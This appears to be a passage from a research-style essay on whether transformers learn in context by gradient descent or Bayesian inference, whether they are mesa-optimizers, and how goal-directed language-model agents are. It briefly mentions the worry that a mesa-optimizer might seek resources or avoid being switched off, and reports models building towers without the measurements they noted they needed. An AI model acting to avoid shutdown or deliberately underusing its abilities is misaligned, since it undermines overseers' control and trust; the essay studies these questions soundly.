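Suppose a prompt gives two examples, an input of 1 with the answer 2 and an input of 2 with the answer 4, and the model has to give the answer for 3. Gradient descent could fit the line y = wx, starting from w = 0. The squared error is (w − 2)²/2 + (2w − 4)²/2, and its gradient at w = 0 is −10. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes w to 1, which moves the prediction for 3 from 0 to 3, closer to the correct answer of 6.

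The attention layer gets the same result without calculating w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then multiplies the two answers by these products and adds the results, giving 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Finally, it multiplies the total by 0.1, a constant stored in its weights, to get a prediction of 3.

The layer also subtracts the prediction from w = 1 from each example's answer, leaving 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5, the same prediction that gradient descent makes after two steps.

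This is the one-number rule with α = 0.1, on a task with h = 5, except that the transformer does the whole calculation, including the part that other code did for the one-number rule.

### What small trained transformers do

The construction shows what a transformer can compute, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a model. When von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems, the models with linear attention closely matched gradient descent. The match was weaker with softmax and layer normalisation, which ordinary transformers use. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the result with one layer of linear attention, by proving that a single gradient descent step is optimal in that setting.

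*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers instead use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the example above, dividing the slope of 10 by the curvature of 5 gives the correct answer, w = 2, in one step.

Tests on unfamiliar prompts cast doubt on both proposals. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained transformers on regression problems with 20 input dimensions, but kept all the training inputs within a 10-dimensional part of that space. Each prompt contained 40 examples. The models did well on new problems of the same kind but failed when the inputs varied in all 20 dimensions. Ordinary least squares, the standard formula for fitting a line, handles both cases. Even on familiar inputs,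 the transformers' error with many examples was orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares.

Selection for low error on the training prompts does not select for a general method of reducing error. For example, if the second of two inputs is always zero during training, how strongly an attention layer responds to that input never affects the loss, so training does not push the strength of that response toward a sensible value.

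*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports similar failures after researchers rescaled the answers or widened the range of inputs. The hand-built linear layer would handle rescaled answers, because doubling every answer in the prompt doubles its prediction. These transformers must have learned something less general, even though their prompts contained the information they needed. Their failure seems to come more from the behavior they learned in training than from an inability to do the task, and the same seems true of VeLO's drift after the stated end of a run.

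### Do large language models use gradient descent?

These small models were all trained on prompts made up of regression problems. Large language models are trained on ordinary text, and they learn in context even though nobody directly trains them to. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results from the small models do not carry over to large language models.

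They point out that if the construction were scaled up to LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices would have to be zero. LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are much less sparse. The construction also needs a multiplier that depends on the number of examples. If a prompt repeats the two examples above six times, a layer with a fixed multiplier of 0.1 moves w to 6 instead of 1, and the error on those examples becomes four times what it was before the step.

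LLaMA-7B's predictions also changed considerably when Shen and colleagues reordered eight examples in a news-classification prompt. Reordering doesn't change a gradient calculated from a whole batch of examples. It does affect variants of gradient descent that process examples one at a time, though much less than it affected the model.

Shen and colleagues then trained the model's weights on the same examples instead of putting them in the prompt. With eight examples, the trained model was only 42% accurate on the news task, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. In-context learning generally did better and improved faster as they added examples. The two methods also assigned high probability to different words. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a familiar task from the examples in the prompt and use what it has already learned about it.

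This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning in large models is simply gradient descent on those weights. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on some smaller model inside the transformer, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few plausible locations for such a model. Checking every possible subset of weights would take far too much computation.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block's output as a particular change to the block's weights. Suppose that an attention layer outputs 3 with the examples in the prompt and 2 without them, and the next layer multiplies this by 4. The output with the examples is 12. Without them, raising the multiplier to 6 also gives 12, so the examples have the same effect as raising that weight by 2. This newer result seems to support the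 view that all transformers perform gradient descent in context, but it needs careful interpretation.

We can call this increase a step of gradient descent on the loss −2W, where W is the weight and the learning rate is 1. But we could invent a loss like this for *any* change. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and the result holds even for a transformer with random, untrained weights. They get a more meaningful loss only by adding assumptions. With linear attention and suitable weights, their implied update is a gradient descent step on the squared error of the examples. They also found similarities to ordinary fine-tuning in experiments on models trained on linear functions.

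### Learning as Bayesian inference

The main rival account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. On this view, pretraining gives the model something like prior beliefs about which tasks are likely, and the examples in a prompt update those beliefs.

The two accounts can predict the same output, so a match on one prompt cannot show which calculation a transformer performs. In the two-example problem, suppose a statistician expects w to be near 0, with a variance of 1, and thinks the answers contain noise with a variance of 5. Bayes' rule then gives an estimate for w of 10/(5 + 5) = 1, the same as one step of gradient descent. If each example appears six times in the prompt and the statistician treats each repetition as new evidence, the estimate rises to 60/(30 + 5), or about 1.7, while the gradient step overshoots to 6.

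*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with two Bayesian predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks, while the generalizing predictor assumes that it comes from the wider range of tasks from which the training tasks were drawn.

Suppose that training involved only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. A prompt shows balls drawn from an unknown urn, and the model has to predict the next one. The two predictors give these probabilities for red:

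| Balls in the prompt | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 red, 1 blue | 76% | 67% |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 80% | 60% |

The second prompt probably comes from a new urn, but the memorizing predictor can only match it to one of the two urns it has memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor when training included few tasks, and like the generalizing one when it included many. With an intermediate number of tasks, the transformers generalized first and later switched to memorizing. A formula with three adjustable constants predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using their weights.

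The formula derives which strategy a learner should prefer from how well each one fits the training data and how complicated it is. This is a successful use of the design stance, and it doesn't require assuming that the transformer itself wants accurate predictions.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before, and found four subcircuits inside the models. The circuit for generalizing well includes an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. After 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 5, 3, it would favour 7, because 7 followed both earlier 3s. One of the memorizing circuits summarises the sequence and uses the summary to retrieve a pattern stored in the weights.

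An induction head learns from its context by looking things up rather than by calculating an error and reducing it, so in-context learning does not require an internal objective. Both types of circuit can reduce prediction error, and training determined which one the model used.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers came very close to the exact Bayesian answer on problems with too many possibilities to memorize, even with sequences much longer than those in training. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that existing proofs rely on specific assumptions and do not show that language models perform Bayesian inference on every prompt.

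### Is this mesa-optimization?

Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of that term requires an internal search guided by a represented objective. The term fits the transformers better than it fits VeLO in one respect, because the transformers go from raw examples to an improved prediction by themselves, while VeLO relies on other code to calculate a gradient from the data.

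One objection is that an attention layer cannot compute the gradient of an arbitrary loss. It applies one formula, which is the gradient step for squared error. If the objective were the absolute error, the sum of the distances between predictions and answers, the same learning rate would take w from 0 to 0.3 instead of 1. No prompt can make the hand-built layer take that step. Since we can invent an objective to fit almost any program, critics reasonably want an optimizer to be able to switch objectives.

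That requirement may be too strict, since a chess program that can only play chess still searches for good moves. A better objection is that the layer never evaluates anything. It does not calculate the squared error at w = 1 or compare it with the error at w = 0. When repeated examples take w to 6, the error rises, and the layer cannot respond. It is about as much of a mesa-optimizer as the one-number rule would be with the gradient calculation inside it.

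*MesaNet* (2025) describes a design that includes a real optimizer. Its layers solve for the linear model that best fits the sequence so far, stopping when they meet a set criterion. Engineers wrote the solver, but training determines which quantities it fits. This is almost the reverse of VeLO, where training produced the optimizer and the user supplies the loss. MesaNet language models with up to a billion parameters did better than transformers early in a sequence but worse on tasks that needed a long context.

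People also disagree about how much the name matters. The usual worry about mesa-optimizers is that a system with an objective about the outside world might have reasons to gain resources or avoid being switched off. Minimizing the squared error on a few examples gives a transformer no such reasons. The standard reply is that an ordinary training program has no objective about the outside world either, yet people still call what it does optimization. Both points seem right, but the reply shows only that the label is legitimate. In a regression prompt, the transformer's answer does not affect what it receives next, so it cannot use that answer to steer anything.

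### A board inside a game predictor

Predicting how actions will change the world requires more than fitting a line to examples. The evidence that transformers can contain world models is much stronger than the evidence for learned optimizers.

The classic example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model was given only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. The researchers then trained separate networks, called probes, which successfully predicted from the model's activations which squares held black or white discs.

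A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also ran a causal test. They altered the activations to change a disc's colour in the model's internal representation of the board. The model's predictions then shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Othello-GPT learned to predict which moves come next. Its internal model of the board does not give it the goal of winning, because the same model would be just as useful to a program whose goal was to lose.

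### A language model in a grid world

Language-model agents are a harder case because they act on instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received a text map of the whole grid and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal.

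It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests it was not relying on a simple habit such as moving right.

In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It otherwise handles a changing goal quite well, but here it went for a useless key out of habit.

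They also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. One type of probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares. It was good at finding the approximate positions of the agent and the goal but poor at finding walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one.

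The second figure suggests that some failures come from false information, not from the lack of a goal. A person who walks to the wrong station because of a misprinted map is still trying to catch a train. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a fair number of these matches could be coincidences.

Other probes found traces of plans. After the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before it wrote out its reasoning, a probe predicted its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

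The causal test was less successful than the one on Othello-GPT. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they edited every layer at once, either where the model processes the grid or just before it outputs a move. Editing every layer where the model processes the grid is much like giving it a different grid. The experiments therefore show that the model has information about where the goal is, but not that the map the probes found guides its moves.

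### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt and colleagues applied their score, which measures how fully a model uses its abilities, to eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight are now well behind the best available. Each model did every task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 centimetres to 0.2. The models could measure as often as they liked, but all of them took fewer measurements per block when building the tower was only the first part of a larger task.

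Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each. Three of the readings were above 10 centimetres, which was impossible for any of the blocks. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built the towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. The ranking was also similar, with some exceptions, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that the answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did not perform as well as its abilities allowed.

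These results suggest that the prompt supplies the goal, while training strongly affects how persistently a model works towards it. A model that has goals may still score low. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring carefully.

### Which objective would it be?

A language model could be pursuing any of at least three objectives: low error on the examples in its prompt, low next-token loss over pretraining, or success at the task that the prompt sets. Suppose a prompt asks the model to label film reviews as positive or negative, but gives examples with every label reversed. A model pursuing low error on the examples would label a new favourable review negative, while one pursuing the stated task would label it positive. A model pursuing low next-token loss would choose whichever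 label would usually follow such a prompt in the training text.

**Next-token loss** is the objective that pretraining selects for, but it is probably the weakest candidate. The trained model cannot lower its loss on text it has already processed, though it could pursue low loss on the text it is writing. Suppose that 60% of stories with a certain opening continue with unpredictable dialogue and 40% with a simple list of numbers. A model that reproduces the patterns of its training text would start the list 40% of the time, while one that pursued low loss on its own text would always start it. Pretraining does not select for this pursuit, because the model's predictions do not affect which token comes next in the training text.

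Lowering error on the examples in the prompt is a better description of what the small regression models do. If every answer in the prompt is reversed, the hand-built layer fits the reversed answers, so at most it pursues lowering whatever error the examples define. The same description fits a gradient-only rule and, like that rule, the layer applies its formula even when this increases the error. Trained transformers also fail on unfamiliar prompts, even though they have all the examples they need.

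The task in the prompt is the best candidate for the objective that a language-model agent pursues. GPT-OSS-20B went to the marked square wherever it was on the grid, and fetched a key when it needed one. Unlike VeLO, it can receive a goal as an input, so researchers can change the goal while keeping everything else the same. Saying that it aims to reach the marked square is a much shorter way to predict its route on a new grid than listing its 20 billion weights. This description is incomplete, because the model was also drawn to keys it had no use for, but people too get distracted without losing their goals.

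### Prediction and reward

Butlin argues that a model trained only to predict text has no goals, because its outputs never affect which text comes next in training. It may write convincing plans for a character who wants to escape from prison, but it learned to do so much as a supervised imitator learns to copy an agent's moves.

Reinforcement learning changes this. Developers use it after pretraining to train reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-20B, for example by rewarding correct final answers. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the reward can strengthen an early step of reasoning because it made a correct answer possible later. We could instead treat a whole answer as one choice. The model would then face something like a bandit problem, which in Butlin's view generally does not produce agents. But the step-by-step description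 seems better, and it clearly applies when a model learns to use tools over many steps.

So a model could start out without goals in Butlin's sense and acquire them during later training. The grid-world and block-building studies cannot show how much this would change its behaviour, because neither compared a model before and after reinforcement learning.

### Learning to learn from reward

Meta-reinforcement learning rewards a system for learning well. RL², which Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a recurrent network on many tasks. The network receives its previous action and reward as inputs and keeps its memory between episodes of the same task. Training maximizes the total reward over all the episodes of a task. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task through its memory alone.

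Scoring several episodes together can make exploration worthwhile. Suppose that one door always gives 1 point. A second door gives 3 points every time in a quarter of tasks, and nothing in the rest. With one episode, the first door is better, since the second gives 0.75 points on average. With ten episodes, always choosing the first door scores 10. Starting with the second door, and switching to the first if it gives nothing, scores 14.25 on average. Training over all ten episodes therefore favours a network that gives up some reward to gain information and then uses it.

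This is much closer to pursuing an objective than anything VeLO is known to do, because the network's later choices depend on what its earlier choices achieved. If training also included tasks in which the controls were reversed, the network could learn to detect the reversal and compensate without any change to its weights. But an adaptation the network had practised would be weaker evidence of a general goal than one it had not practised.

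A later method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer to predict the actions in long records of other systems learning by reinforcement. The transformer also gets better at new tasks within its context, but it learned to do so by imitation. Butlin's account probably implies that the RL² network has a goal and the distilled transformer doesn't, even if they improve in the same way.

Ordinary language models can also improve when a prompt contains their earlier attempts and scores. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that attention can weight earlier attempts by their scores, much as a standard reinforcement learning method does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. If it holds approximately in real models, "raise whatever score is supplied" might describe them the way it describes DiscoRL's rule.

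### A map and a destination

A world model makes some kinds of goal pursuit possible, but it doesn't determine the goal. The map inside GPT-OSS-20B would be equally useful if the instruction were to stay as far as possible from the marked square. To act on either instruction, the model needs a way to rank the places on the map and turn the ranking into moves.

The map represents the marked square much better than the walls, but that doesn't necessarily mean it reflects a goal. The prompt mentions the goal square, and a model asked only to describe the grid might represent it just as clearly. Researchers could check this by giving the model the same grid with different instructions and comparing the maps.

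Researchers could also try to change only the model's representation of where the goal is, leaving the grid and the instructions alone. If the model then found its way to the new position, including around walls that had not been in its way before, its internal map would be guiding its moves towards a destination. If the instruction were to avoid the marked square, the same edit should send the model away from the new position.
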